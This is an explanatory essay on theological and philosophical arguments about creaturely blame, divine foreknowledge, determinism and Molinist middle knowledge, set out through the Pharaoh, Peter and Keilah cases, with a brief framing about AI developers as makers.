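# Can a created being be blamed for what its maker foresaw or intended? Theological answers and their use for designed AI

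## The problem and the questions a judge must ask

Christian and Muslim thinkers have argued for some sixteen centuries over whether a being can deserve blame for doing wrong when the God who made it knew beforehand what it would do, could have made it differently, and intended what happened. Most of them held both that God governs the world and that God judges people justly, so they had to explain how both could be true. The debate is now also useful for thinking about AI, because developers too choose the dispositions of what they make and can foresee some of the wrong it will do. Here, "maker" means whoever brings a being into existence with a given nature, whether God or a team of engineers.

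### Pharaoh and the potter

The standard case comes from the book of Exodus. Moses asks Pharaoh, the king of Egypt, to let the enslaved Israelites go. Pharaoh refuses, and God sends ten plagues on the country. In *Exodus, Chapter 4*, from the annotated Bible of the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), God tells Moses before the first plague that he will harden Pharaoh's heart and that Pharaoh will not let the people go. God then instructs Moses to tell Pharaoh that his firstborn son will die because he refused.

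The pattern repeats as the plagues go on. In USCCB's *Exodus, Chapter 9*, God hardens Pharaoh during the sixth plague and then explains, through Moses, that he has let Pharaoh live to show him God's power. During the hail, Pharaoh confesses that he and his people are at fault. When the hail stops, the narrator says that Pharaoh "sinned again". USCCB's *Exodus, Chapter 10* opens with God telling Moses that he has made Pharaoh and his servants obstinate so that he can perform his signs. Two verses later, Moses asks Pharaoh, in God's name, how long he will refuse to submit.

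The Archdiocese of Washington's *Does God Harden Human Hearts?* gives the common reply that Pharaoh hardens his own heart through the first five plagues, and that God, by hardening it later, accepts a decision Pharaoh had already made. The order of events gives this some support, but God had announced the hardening before any plague began. And when Pharaoh begs forgiveness after the eighth plague, the locusts, God hardens his heart again, which is difficult to describe as accepting a settled decision.

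The bishops' editors instead explain, in a note to chapter 4, that ancient Israelites routinely attributed out-of-character behaviour to a superhuman power and saw no conflict between God's rule over everything and a person's responsibility. This is a useful account of what the first readers believed, but it gives no reason to think they were right.

In his first-century letter to the Christians of Rome, Paul uses Pharaoh as an example of a man God hardened. He then imagines someone objecting, in the wording of The Holy See's *New American Bible* (2002): "Why (then) does he still find fault? For who can oppose his will?" Paul responds by asking who a human being is to talk back to God, and whether a made thing asks its maker why he made it that way. He adds that a potter has the right to make two vessels from the same lump of clay, one for a noble purpose and one for an ignoble one.

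According to the editors' notes that The Holy See prints with the chapter, Paul's reply mostly rejects an argument that puts humanity on a level with God, and does less to explain God's ways. The reply also covers only half of the complaint. The potter's right may settle what he is free to make, but the objector had asked about blame, and no potter blames a pot for its shape. Some interpreters think the clay has some part in how the vessel turns out, because clay resists the hand and a potter has to respond to it. They also point to Paul's later stress on God's patience. Augustine, the North African bishop, later drew on the chapter for his doctrine that even a good will is God's gift.

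Paul's image also widens the case, because the clay complains of how its maker created it, while in Exodus God works on a grown man who already has a character. The theologian Visala (2022), in *How Might Experimental Philosophy and Ethics Help to Solve the Problem*, makes a similar distinction between two versions of the story. In one, God intervenes in Pharaoh's thinking. In the other, God has arranged Pharaoh's character, history and surroundings so that Pharaoh is certain to refuse without any intervention. Visala adds that if God determines everything people do, whatever holds for Pharaoh holds for everyone.

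A believer can escape the difficulty in three ways, but each means giving something up. If God left Pharaoh's answer open, then God's plans depend on choices he does not control. If Pharaoh deserves no blame, then divine judgment loses its basis. According to Visala's *Free Will*, the third-century theologian Origen started from judgment instead, reasoning that since a final judgment is coming, people must control their own choices. Finally, a believer could say that God did wrong, but few can say that of a God they hold to be perfectly good.

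### The terms

A person is blameworthy for an act if they deserve blame for it because of what they did and how they came to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who comes upon a car accident, has a mobile phone, and does not call for help. A trainer may scold a puppy because scolding works, but that does not show that the puppy deserves it. In the sense used here, which the philosopher Derk Pereboom calls basic desert, a person deserves blame simply for having done the act, given its moral status, whether or not blaming them does any good. Someone who deserves blame can still be forgiven. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), desert is a strong reason to blame, but other considerations can outweigh it.

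Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives the example of a voter choosing between two candidates. She seems able to vote for either. If determinism is true, the state of the world before she was born, together with the laws of nature, ensured which box she would mark.

Theological determinism is the view that God determines every event, including every human choice, as the past and the laws of nature do in causal determinism. A believer who says that God controls everything may hold a weaker view, that God only foresees each choice, allows it and works it into his plans. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Determinism* suggests that the two differ because theological determinists hold that God's decree is unconditional, meaning that nothing outside God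 moves him to choose one thing over another. A God who first looks to see what Pharaoh would do, and then plans around it, does not meet this condition.

Compatibilism is the view that an act can be free and blameworthy even if something determined it. Compatibilists point out that, even if determinism is true, a person picks up a cup of coffee because she wants coffee, while her heart beats whatever she wants. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought a person acts freely if she does what she wants and nothing stops her. This test is too weak, because someone who is hallucinating can pass it. Later compatibilists therefore add further conditions, such as being able to recognise reasons and act on them. Theological compatibilism holds that a creature can be blameworthy for an act even if God determined it.

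Libertarian freedom, which is unrelated to the political doctrine, requires that neither prior causes nor God determine the choice. If someone wants both to read and to watch a film, and chooses to read, she had libertarian freedom only if she could have chosen the film with her desires, her mood and the entire past exactly the same. Compatibilists object that if nothing about her settles the choice, chance does, and chance gives her no more control than determinism would. Libertarians usually answer that she exercises control in making the choice, and that nothing has to fix the outcome beforehand.

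### Two verdicts

A judge must decide both whether the creature is blameworthy and whether the maker is guilty. People often treat the second verdict as the reverse of the first. Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher who defended libertarian freedom, did so in a 1788 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Reid wrote that if some other being caused the determination of a man's will, the act is that being's deed and "is solely imputed to him". With the word "solely", Reid both acquits the man and convicts whoever moved him, and each conclusion needs its own argument.

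Someone who hires a killer is guilty of murder, and so is the killer. Reid could answer that the killer chose to take the money, so the example does not prove that two parties can share the blame for an act that one of them determined. But it does show that blaming one party more need not mean blaming the other less. Visala makes the same point about theology, and adds that a theologian who has shown that humans are responsible must still show that God is not.

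All four combinations of verdicts are therefore possible. Most theologians want the creature to be blameworthy and the maker innocent. Reid's rule gives the opposite verdicts for any act that God determined. A judge might also convict both, as with the hired killer, or neither, which is roughly Pereboom's position. On his view, called hard determinism, nobody is blameworthy in the basic sense if God determines everything. God's causing a murder is then like his causing an earthquake. He needs a justification for the suffering, but he has not caused anything that deserves blame.

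The verdicts on Pharaoh and on God also affect each other, most of all for compatibilists. If God can determine what people want without taking away their freedom, he could have made a world in which everyone freely wanted what is good. So the argument that leaves Pharaoh open to blame also removes the easiest defence of God, that free creatures are necessarily beyond his control. Libertarians keep that defence, but they have more trouble explaining how God can be sure of getting what he plans.

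Visala also asks whether the one doing the blaming has the standing to blame. A politician who secretly helped to organise an unlawful protest is in no position to denounce the protesters on television, even though they may well deserve blame, because the politician was involved and is being hypocritical. The same could be true of a God who hardens Pharaoh and then rebukes him. Paul's objector, who asks why God still finds fault, might mean that Pharaoh is innocent, that God is guilty, or only that God is in no position to complain. Each charge needs a different answer, and Paul's reply that the potter has a right over the clay addresses at most the charge that God is guilty.

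### Who holds that God determines human acts

The disputes run across two religions and a long stretch of time. The schools differ first on whether God determines what people do.

| Thinker or school | Dates | Does God determine human acts? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Augustine, North African bishop | 354–430 | Scholars disagree; he denied that God determines evil |
| Pelagius, Christian moral teacher and Augustine's opponent | c. 354–after 418 | No |
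| Mu'tazilites, Muslim theologians of Basra and Baghdad | from the eighth century | No |
| Ash'arites, Muslim followers of al-Ash'ari | from the tenth century | Yes |
| Thomas Aquinas, Italian friar | 1225–1274 | Scholars disagree |
| John Calvin, French Protestant reformer | 1509–1564 | Yes |
| Luis de Molina, Spanish Jesuit | 1535–1600 | No |
| Jonathan Edwards, American Puritan | 1703–1758 | Yes |
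| Open theists, mostly Protestant thinkers | from the late twentieth century | No |

A school with a "yes" in the last column may still blame wrongdoers. Calvin and Edwards blamed sinners as firmly as Pelagius did. A "no" does not clear the maker of blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that theological determinists often argue against their rivals that a God who knowingly puts people where they will sin, or who merely lets them commit horrors he could stop, also bears some responsibility.

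### The questions in order

A judge can sort any case of this kind by asking five questions. The first four help decide whether the creature is blameworthy. The maker's guilt depends mainly on the fifth, but before addressing it the judge must know what the maker knew and what it supplied.

1. What did the maker know? It may have known for certain what the creature would do. It may also have known what the creature would do in every situation it might meet, and picked the situation accordingly. God tells Moses the outcome in advance, but knowing that a man will refuse is not obviously the same as making him refuse.

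2. What did the maker give the creature, and what did it hold back? A creature can have sound reason and bad desires. It can also lack some help without which it would never have wanted the good, and then the judge must ask whether the maker owed it that help.

3. If the creature could not have done otherwise, what prevented it? A man in chains cannot leave the room however much he wants to. Pharaoh wore no chains: after the ninth plague, in the translation that USCCB publishes, God hardened his heart and he "was unwilling" to let the people go. Hardening does not seem to have destroyed anyone's judgment, either. God had made Pharaoh's servants obstinate along with him, and they could still see that Egypt was being ruined and urge him to give in.

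4. Whose act was it? Part of this is whether it matters that a person with a plan, and not blind nature, did the determining. Philosophers test the point with Alfred Mele's story of a goddess who assembles an embryo so that the adult will perform a particular act thirty years later. The other part arises if God creates the human act itself, since it is then unclear what remains for the human being to own.

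5. What must the maker answer for? Here the judge asks whether the maker aimed at the wrong or knowingly failed to prevent it, whether its part in the wrong makes it guilty, and whether it has kept the standing to blame. In Pharaoh's case God declares his aim, which is to display his power and make his name known throughout the earth. Anyone who wants to acquit him has to explain how he could aim at the display, bring about the refusal that made room for it, and still not be at fault for the refusal.

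## Whether being foreknown excuses

God tells Moses in advance that Pharaoh will refuse, but God also hardens Pharaoh's heart, so the story cannot show whether foreknowledge alone excuses someone. Peter's denial of Jesus is a clearer case. On the night of his arrest, Jesus tells Peter, one of his closest followers, that Peter will deny him three times before morning. Peter does so when people question him in the high priest's courtyard. Nobody hardens Peter's heart, so if he has an excuse, it has to be that God already knew what he would do.

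If being foreknown were an excuse, it would excuse everyone, since God is supposed to know what everyone will do. Boethius, a sixth-century Roman philosopher, reasoned in *Consolation of Philosophy, Book 5 Prose 3* that if God's foresight cannot err, human choices are not free and nobody deserves punishment or reward. He went on to offer a way to avoid that conclusion. In *Divine Omniscience and Voluntary Action*, the American philosopher Nelson Pike (1965) wrote that Boethius had rightly suspected a conflict but had not found everything that goes into it, and Pike set out to supply the rest.

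### The argument

A quick version of the argument rests on a slip. Whatever God knows must be so; God knew that Peter would deny Jesus; so Peter had to do it. The trouble is that "must" can attach in two places. Let K stand for "God knows that" and □ for "necessarily":

- Necessarily, if God knows that p, then p: □(Kp → p).
- If God knows that p, then necessarily p: Kp → □p.

"Necessarily, if God knows that p, then p" is true of any knower, not just God, because nobody can know a falsehood. If a teacher knows that a pupil is sitting, then the pupil is sitting. But the pupil could have stood, and then the teacher would have known something else. Peter's excuse requires a different claim, that if God knows that p, then p is necessary, and this does not follow from the first.

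The philosopher Hunt (1999), in *On Augustine's Way Out*, argues that a careful defender of the argument can get the stronger necessity without the slip, by adding that God's knowledge is already in the past. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004) does this for a person who will answer a telephone tomorrow. With Peter in that person's place, and slightly shortened, it goes:

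1. Before Peter was born, God infallibly believed that Peter would deny Jesus.
2. Nobody can now do anything about what has already happened (the fixity of the past).
3. So nobody can now do anything about God's having held that belief.
4. Necessarily, if God believed that Peter would deny Jesus, then Peter denies Jesus (this is what "infallibly" means).
5. If nobody can do anything about one fact, and that fact necessarily brings another with it, then nobody can do anything about the other fact either (the transfer of necessity).
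6. So Peter cannot do otherwise than deny Jesus.
7. A person who cannot do otherwise does not act freely (the need for alternatives).
8. So Peter does not deny Jesus freely.

Step 4 uses only the harmless kind of necessity. The kind that might excuse Peter comes from the fixity of the past, and step 5 transfers it to his act. Philosophers broadly agree that the conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to show that a premise is false.

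The argument that being foreknown excuses depends on the foreknowledge being infallible. Someone may know that classes begin on a certain date, but events could still have proved that person wrong, so this knowledge leaves the future open. So does a weather forecast, or a developer's statistical prediction of how often a system will misbehave.

Pike reached step 6 by asking what power a man would need to refrain from an act that God believed he would do. As *Of God and Freedom* (Saunders, 1966) restates it, the man would have to be able to make God's belief false, bring it about that God had not held it, or bring it about that God had not existed. All three look impossible.

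Some people welcome the conclusion. Jonathan Edwards used a version of the argument against libertarian freedom, which he did not think blame required. The argument is a problem mainly for people who believe both that God's foreknowledge is infallible and that blame requires libertarian freedom.

### Replies that leave God knowing the future

In Augustine's dialogue *On Free Choice of the Will*, his friend Evodius asks how God can justly punish sins that must happen because He foreknew them. Augustine answers that knowing about an event does not force it to happen. If Evodius knew that a man was going to sin, he would not be forcing the man to sin, just as remembering a past event does not force it to have happened. Augustine then asks why God cannot "justly punish what He does not force to be done".

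The comparison with human foresight is weak, and Augustine saw part of the reason. He held that people see the future only through causes and signs that already exist. If God foresaw Peter's denial that way, the knowledge would not compel Peter, but the causes God inferred it from might. Memory is a better model, because the event explains the memory and not the other way round. On this model, Peter's denial explains God's earlier belief about it. How a future act could inform a mind in advance remains unclear.

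None of the eight steps mentions compulsion, so a defender of the argument can agree that God's knowledge forces nobody and still ask which premise is false. On Hunt's reading, Augustine grants everything up to step 6 and denies step 7. Most of Augustine's successors tried to block the argument at an earlier step.

Boethius denied step 1. In his view God is outside time, and all of history is present to God at once. God therefore did not believe anything before Peter was born, so there is no past belief to be fixed. Thomas Aquinas adopted the idea and compared God to the centre of a circle, which is equally present to every point on the circumference. The usual defence adds that watching someone act does not make the act unavoidable.

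The main objection is that we seem to have no more control over a timeless fact than over a past one. If the first three steps are rewritten with "God timelessly knows", Peter is in the same position as before. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen adds that a timeless God could still put what he knows into time, for instance by having a stone slab inscribed with what someone will do in 2034. Jesus's words to Peter are very like such an inscription. Hunt makes the simpler point that a steering wheel would be no freer if it moved at exactly the same moment as the driver's hands. Watching leaves an act free because the act explains what the watcher sees, whatever the timing. If this is right, Boethius's reply depends on Augustine's idea about explanation, and timelessness adds little to it.

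William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century English friar, denied that step 2 holds in general, because some statements about the past are partly about the future. Hunt's example is the statement that Augustine wrote a certain book in 428, nine hundred years before Ockham would flee Avignon. By the year 1000 the book had been written, but its writing had not settled whether Ockham would flee. Philosophers call the writing of the book a hard fact and the whole statement a soft one. Ockham's followers hold that God's belief in 428 that Ockham would flee is also soft, so it was not yet fixed in the year 1000 and could not fix anything else.

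Defenders claim less than the power over the past that this seems to give Peter. Saunders argued that the power to refrain is only the power to do something that, if done, would mean that the past had been different. If Saunders had not written his article, Caesar's assassination would have been different, because it would not have preceded the article by two thousand years. Nobody would conclude from this that he had no choice about writing it. In 1986, Alvin Plantinga defended the same kind of power over God's beliefs, arguing that Peter could have kept faith and that, if he had, God would always have believed that he would.

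Caesar's example is a little too easy, because only the killing's relation to something later would have changed. A belief is a state that somebody was actually in. Hunt points out that the composer Gustav Mahler once believed his Second Symphony would ensure his fame, and nothing that happened afterwards could make it false that he had believed it. God's beliefs seem to belong to the past in the same way. Ockham's defenders often answer that God's belief is different because it guarantees the later event. But Hunt, in *Theological Fatalism as an Aporetic Problem*, notes that if determinism is true, the state of the world long ago, together with the laws of nature, also guarantees what people do now. By the same test, that ancient state would be a soft fact, which almost nobody believes.

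More recent writers drop the distinction between hard and soft facts. They say the past is fixed only where it does not depend on what people will do later. Origen had already written that God knows an event because it will happen, rather than the event happening because God knows it. Patrick Todd replies with a case in which God punished someone yesterday for what that person will do tomorrow. The punishment depends on the later act just as God's belief does, but it has already happened, so the person seems unable to avoid the act that earned it. Defenders answer with time travel stories in which, they think, part of the past is not yet fixed because it depends on what someone does later. Todd's case seems more persuasive than these stories, although neither side can make the other give up its intuition.

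Few people dispute step 5, the transfer of necessity. Luis de Molina may have done so, but his theory of what God knows does not by itself show that any premise is false.

### Blame without alternatives

That leaves step 7, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt attacked in 1969 with a kind of story that others have since retold in many versions. In a typical one, a neurosurgeon, Black, wants Smith dead. Black puts a device in the brain of Jones, who also hates Smith. If Jones is about to decide against killing Smith, the device will make her decide to kill him. Jones decides to kill him on her own, so the device does nothing. It seems that Jones could not have decided otherwise but is still to blame, because the device, in Frankfurt's phrase, "played no role at all" in what she did.

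Critics reply that Jones keeps a small alternative, since she could have shown the sign that would have set off the device. They also ask how Black can predict her decision from the sign. If the sign guarantees her decision, something has determined it, and the example assumes what it was meant to prove. If it does not, she could still have decided the other way.

Hunt thinks infallible foreknowledge makes a better example than Frankfurt's own. It needs no sign or device, leaves Peter no alternatives at all, and causes nothing. Hunt turns this into a dilemma for the argument. If any step before step 7 fails, so does the argument. If those steps hold, Peter cannot do otherwise, but only because of something that had no part in his denying Jesus. That makes him a counterexample to step 7, so the argument fails there.

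This is the best of the replies that keep foreknowledge, mainly because it does not depend on an odd account of time or of God's mind. It works equally well for an infallible being that is not God. But the dilemma persuades only someone who still judges Peter free at step 6. A person who thinks freedom means being able to go on from the actual past in more than one way will judge that Peter is not free, and will say that it makes no difference what ruled out the alternatives. Others accept Frankfurt's example as a rare exception and keep the rule for everything that does not closely resemble it. Foreknowledge does not resemble it very closely, since Black's device would have interfered if Jones had wavered and God's knowledge never interferes.

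John Martin Fischer also thinks people can be responsible without the freedom to do otherwise. In *Replies by John Martin Fischer* (2017), he holds that foreknowledge is plausibly incompatible with that freedom. Hunt thinks a free act must start with the agent and not with earlier causes, so he would excuse Peter if God had determined the denial, whereas Fischer thinks even a determined act can be blameworthy. A judge who relies on the claim that blame does not need alternatives should therefore be clear about whose version it is, because Hunt's does not support blaming Pharaoh if God determined his refusal.

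### The God who takes risks

Open theists accept that foreknowledge and libertarian freedom conflict, and they give up foreknowledge by denying step 1. Some say there is not yet any truth about what Peter will freely do. Others, including Richard Swinburne in *In Defence of Open Theism* (2017), which starts from Pike's argument, think there may be such a truth but that nobody could know it infallibly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Providence* explains that if neither God nor nature controls what someone will decide, God could guess correctly but would have no reason for his belief that guaranteed it was right. Open theists add that not knowing what cannot be known is no defect in God.

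Peter's case is awkward for open theists. If God did not know what Peter would do, Jesus had no basis for telling him. An open theist can say that Jesus predicted it from Peter's character, but such a prediction might have been wrong, and most Christians have not thought that this one could be.

The more common complaint is that such a God gambles. Edwin Curley argues that it would be reckless for God to give creatures freedom without knowing how they would use it, since they might destroy themselves. Thomas Flint compares God to a parent with two options. In the first, the parent may have to watch the child go through hard and apparently dangerous times, but knows that she will freely grow into a good and happy person. In the second, the parent has no idea how she will turn out. Flint would take the first option at once, and calls the claim that the second is better "just short of absurd".

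Flint is surely right about which option a parent would prefer. He also admits that real parents have only Option Two, which he finds frustrating and even terrifying. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an open theist can answer that if nobody can know in advance what a free creature will do, God has only Option Two as well, and creates people for the same reason parents have children, because they are worth having. So the analogy shows that certainty would be better, but not that God can have it. Flint thinks God can, because he believes God has middle knowledge, which is knowledge of what each possible free creature would do in any situation.

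The analogy also leaves out the case that matters most for blame, in which the child turns out badly, because Flint's parent knows that the child will turn out well. A God who knew how everyone would turn out also knew who would turn out badly, and made them anyway. An open theist's God can be blamed only for taking the risk, which is less serious but not trivial if the risk was large and other people were going to bear the harm.

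### Knowledge that comes too late

William Hasker, an open theist, argues that foreknowledge would not have made God's position any safer. He means simple foreknowledge, in which God knows the whole actual future but neither determines it nor knows what would have happened if things had gone differently. Believers often suppose that God uses such knowledge to plan, for example by foreseeing that King Saul will prove unfit and so arranging for David to defeat Goliath and become the next king.

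Hasker (2009), in *Why Simple Foreknowledge Is Still Useless*, replies that this puts things in an impossible order, meaning an order of explanation, not of time. If God bases a decision on his foreknowledge, the decision must come after the foreknowledge. But his foreknowledge covers the whole future, including his own decisions, so the decision must also come before the foreknowledge, and it cannot do both. If God knows the whole future, he already knows that he will help David, and why, so he has nothing left to decide.

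Hunt concedes that God could not base an action on his knowledge of that same action, but sees no reason why God could not base it on his knowledge of other events, such as Saul's failure. Knowing that one will do something is also different from willing it. Hunt imagines a time traveller who is horrified to see his future self commit suicide. The traveller knows that he will do it but has not yet decided to. Hasker answers that the traveller may not yet understand his later reasons, whereas God necessarily understands his own. And if the traveller afterwards goes along with what he saw, he only ratifies a choice his future self made.

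Peter's case raises the same problem. Jesus's warning depends on God's knowing that Peter will deny him. But the warning also affects Peter, who remembers it moments after the third denial, so it helps explain his state when he spoke. The warning therefore partly explains the knowledge it depends on. Alexander Pruss tried to break this circle by supposing that Peter had temporarily forgotten the warning and would have done the same without it. Hasker objects that God knows the whole event, including Peter's exact state of mind and brain, which the warning had changed.

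Hunt's answer is more likely to work for decisions that God makes once history is under way, when God can consult other events. It does not seem to help with the decision to create. Every human act depends on that decision, so a God with only simple foreknowledge could not look at what people will do and then decide whether to make them. He would be foreseeing a world he had already decided to make.

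Evodius had also asked why something that must happen in God's creation should not count against the Creator. Augustine's comparison with memory is a weaker answer to this question. Someone who remembers a crime can no longer prevent it, but a maker who knows of the crime before making the criminal can decline to make him. If Hasker is right, though, a God with simple foreknowledge is more like the person remembering than this suggests, because he never has the knowledge while he could still act on it.

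So Peter cannot excuse his denial by saying that God foreknew it. Augustine, Boethius, Ockham, Hunt and Fischer all allow that a foreknown act can be blameworthy, and open theists hold that nobody foreknew his free act. Only someone who accepts every step of Pike's argument and believes that God has infallible foreknowledge could accept this excuse, and that person would have to excuse everyone. If Pharaoh has a better excuse than Peter, it is that God hardened his heart, not that God foretold his refusal to Moses.

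The maker, by contrast, needs a reason to create a being it knows will do wrong, even if that being is entirely to blame for the wrong. How strong the reason must be depends on what the maker knew when it could still decide not to create the being. If it knew only the odds, it has to justify taking a risk, but if it knew what this being and the possible alternatives would each do, it has to justify choosing this one.

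## Choosing which free creatures to make

A God with only simple foreknowledge learns what people will do too late to use that knowledge in deciding whether to make them. Luis de Molina, a Spanish Jesuit, proposed in his *Concordia* (Lisbon, 1588) that God also has knowledge that comes early enough. According to *De Auxiliis Controversy* (Torrijos, 2022), Molina wanted to reconcile human free will with God's knowledge, God's government of the world, and predestination, which is God's eternal decision about who will be saved.

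This middle knowledge covers what each possible free creature would do in any situation, including creatures God never makes and situations that never arise. Philosophers call a statement about what a creature would freely do in a given circumstance a counterfactual of freedom. A God who knows which of these statements are true can get what he wants from free people without making them choose it, by putting them where he knows they will choose it themselves. That seems to leave the blame for any wrong with them, though it is harder to say whether it also clears God.

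### What God knows before he decides

The Jesuits' favourite evidence was a story about David in the first book of Samuel. David has rescued the town of Keilah from the Philistines and is staying there with his men when he hears that King Saul plans to attack. He asks God, using an instrument of divination that gave yes-or-no answers, whether Saul will come and whether the townsmen will hand him over. God answers yes to both. David leaves, so Saul never comes and nobody betrays anyone. As the American philosopher Adams (1977), in *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil*, points out, God's answers would be false if they were ordinary predictions. The Jesuits read them as conditionals:

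- If David stayed in Keilah, Saul would besiege the city.
- If David stayed and Saul laid siege, the townsmen would hand David over.

If Saul and the townsmen would have acted freely, these are counterfactuals of freedom, and God knew them.

Molina fitted this knowledge into a sequence, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge* describes as an order of dependence and not of time:

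1. **Natural knowledge.** God knows everything that must be true and everything that could be. He knows that one plus one is two, that Saul could besiege Keilah, and that Saul could stay at home. No decision of God's could change any of this.
2. **Middle knowledge.** God knows what each possible creature would freely do in each circumstance. These truths could have been different, since Saul could have been such that he would stay at home. But God does not make them true and cannot change them.
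3. **The decision to create.** God chooses which creatures to make and which circumstances to put them in, knowing what would come of each alternative.
4. **Free knowledge.** God knows everything that actually happens. He has this knowledge because he knows his own decision and what free creatures would do if he made it.

This order answers Hasker's complaint about simple foreknowledge, because God knows the counterfactuals before he decides anything. It also seems to help with Peter's denial. Before deciding whether Jesus will warn Peter, God can know that Peter would deny Jesus even if warned. The warning then rests on this truth, which does not depend on whether Jesus gives the warning.

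### The quarrel with the Dominicans

Domingo Báñez, a Dominican friar who held the leading chair of theology at Salamanca, thought Molina had made God depend on his creatures. In Báñez's view, God knows what people will do by knowing his own will. When someone does good, God has moved that person's will with help that always succeeds, which later writers called physical premotion. When someone sins, God has not given that help, and he has foreseen and allowed the sin.

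Molina thought God assists the act but leaves the will able to choose either way. He compared God and the human being to "two people dragging a single boat" with ropes from opposite banks. On this view, two people could receive the same help from God and only one of them repent, and only their own choices would explain the difference. The Dominicans had already attacked this conclusion in 1582, when another Jesuit defended similar ideas at Salamanca.

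Báñez still held that a person whom God moves to repent does so freely. While a man is sitting, he is necessarily sitting, but he keeps the ability to stand. In the same way, Báñez argued, a man whom God moves to repent must repent, but he keeps the ability not to. The comparison does not fully support his claim, because the necessity in the first case comes only from the fact that the man is sitting, whereas God's motion comes first and explains the repentance. Báñez thought that humans cannot understand exactly how God acts on a free will.

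Each side accused the other of heresy. The Dominicans said Molina was close to Pelagius, and the Jesuits said Báñez was close to Calvin. The dispute moved to Rome, where a commission of theologians began examining the *Concordia* in 1598 and repeatedly favoured condemning it. Molina died in 1600 and Báñez in 1604, before the dispute was settled. In August 1607 Pope Paul V concluded that neither side had fallen into the error its opponents alleged. The following month he told both orders that they could go on arguing but must not declare the other side wrong. As Torrijos notes, Rome has still not taken a side.

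### Sixteen histories and four choices

Middle knowledge gives God a great deal of control, but not complete control. Suppose God is thinking of making two people, Anna and Ben. He can make each of them rich or poor, and each can then steal or stay honest. Each person has four possible histories, so together they have 16. In four of the 16, neither of them steals.

Now suppose these counterfactuals of freedom are true:

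- If Anna were poor, she would steal.
- If Anna were rich, she would steal.
- If Ben were poor, he would stay honest.
- If Ben were rich, he would steal.

God still decides who is rich and who is poor, but he no longer decides what either of them does about it. If he makes them both, he can choose among 2 × 2 = 4 histories.

| God makes Anna | God makes Ben | What Anna does | What Ben does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
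| Poor | Poor | Steals | Stays honest |
| Poor | Rich | Steals | Steals |
| Rich | Poor | Steals | Stays honest |
| Rich | Rich | Steals | Steals |

All four histories contain a theft. A history in which both stay honest is possible, because Anna is free and could refrain from stealing. But God cannot bring it about, because she would steal wherever he put her. Flint, a present-day Molinist, uses "feasible" for the worlds God can bring about given the true counterfactuals. The other twelve histories are possible but not feasible.

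This distinction matters for the free will defence, an old argument about evil that believers often make. It holds that wrongdoing comes from creatures who misuse their freedom, and that God was right to give them freedom because it is so valuable. In 1955 J. L. Mackie asked why an all-powerful God did not simply make free people who never do wrong. The usual reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, is that God cannot give someone a free choice and also settle what the choice will be.

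That reply fails if God has middle knowledge, because he would not need to settle anyone's choices. He could create only those possible people who he knew would always choose well. Nelson Pike put the argument this way in 1966, and Alvin Plantinga answered that there might be no such people.

Anna's case illustrates Plantinga's point but doesn't prove it, because God could leave her out and make Ben alone, poor and honest. Plantinga imagines that every possible free creature is like Anna. Whatever else God did, each would do at least one wrong thing if God made it and left it free. He calls this condition transworld depravity. If every possible free creature has it, God can prevent wrongdoing only by making no free creatures or by never letting those he makes act freely.

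Plantinga claims only that this is possible, not that it is true or even plausible. Possibility is enough for him because he wants to show that there is no contradiction in believing in both God and evil. But someone deciding whether God was at fault needs to know whether God actually had a better option.

Adams thinks that, if Molina is right about middle knowledge, God could probably have made many free people who never sinned. Molina believed that God kept Jesus and Mary sinless throughout their lives by giving them help that he knew they would freely accept and act on. Francisco Suárez, a younger Jesuit who defended middle knowledge, held that God can obtain any good free act he chooses in this way. If God has endlessly many ways of helping people from within, it seems likely that some series of them would have kept many other people sinless too. *A counterexample to Plantinga's Free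 Will Defense* goes further, arguing that on standard Molinist assumptions God could always have brought about at least one of two morally perfect worlds, which would make universal transworld depravity impossible.

The example gives a rough sense of how much Plantinga's hypothesis requires. Each of the four counterfactuals could have gone either way, so there are 16 possible sets of truths for God to find. In only one of these would both Anna and Ben steal whatever God did. With ten circumstances to choose from for each of them, it would be one set in more than a million. The hypothesis therefore requires more with every circumstance God could choose, since each creature has to go wrong in all of them. The count doesn't show how probable the hypothesis is, because there is no reason to think the sets equally likely, and because a real life contains thousands of choices, and one wrong choice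 is enough for a creature to go wrong.

### What makes the counterfactuals true

All this assumes that there are truths about what Anna would do, which Adams doubts. A prediction can be true because the event it predicts takes place, but Saul never besieged Keilah, so no actual siege can make it true that he would have besieged the city if David had stayed. David's staying doesn't logically entail a siege either. If prior causes would have guaranteed the siege, the claim would be true, but then Saul would not have been free.

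The obvious remaining candidates, Saul's intentions and character, support only the claim that he would *probably* have besieged the city. He apparently meant to attack, but a free person can change his mind or act out of character. The probability of a siege gave David good reason to leave, but a God who plans all of history infallibly needs more than that. Philosophers call this the grounding objection because it concerns what grounds the truth of the counterfactuals.

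Suárez thought that either "If David had stayed, Saul would have attacked" or "If David had stayed, Saul would not have attacked" had to be true. Adams replies, as the Dominican Diego Álvarez did to Suárez, that someone can deny either one without asserting the other. Saul might or might not have attacked, and perhaps there is nothing more to know.

Molina's own explanation was that God's mind understands creatures so deeply that it knows with certainty what is in itself uncertain. Suárez saw that this does not work, because even God cannot know more about a thing than there is to know about it.

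Suárez instead suggested that each possible creature simply has the property that it would do a certain act in a certain situation. Nothing else in the creature or outside it explains why it has this property and not the opposite one. Adams does not think he understands this idea, but he calls it the least clearly unsatisfactory answer, mainly because it is hard to refute someone who claims to understand it and says it needs no analysis.

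One of Plantinga's several approaches uses a standard theory of counterfactuals, on which "Saul would besiege the city" is true if, among the possible worlds in which David stays, Saul attacks in those most similar to ours. Adams answers that the result depends on which similarities count. A world in which David stays and Saul does not attack might be very similar to ours, since the later history of Israel could go on much as it did, but that is no reason to conclude that Saul would have stayed away. If similarity in people's characters is what counts, the theory again relies on character, which can only make an action probable.

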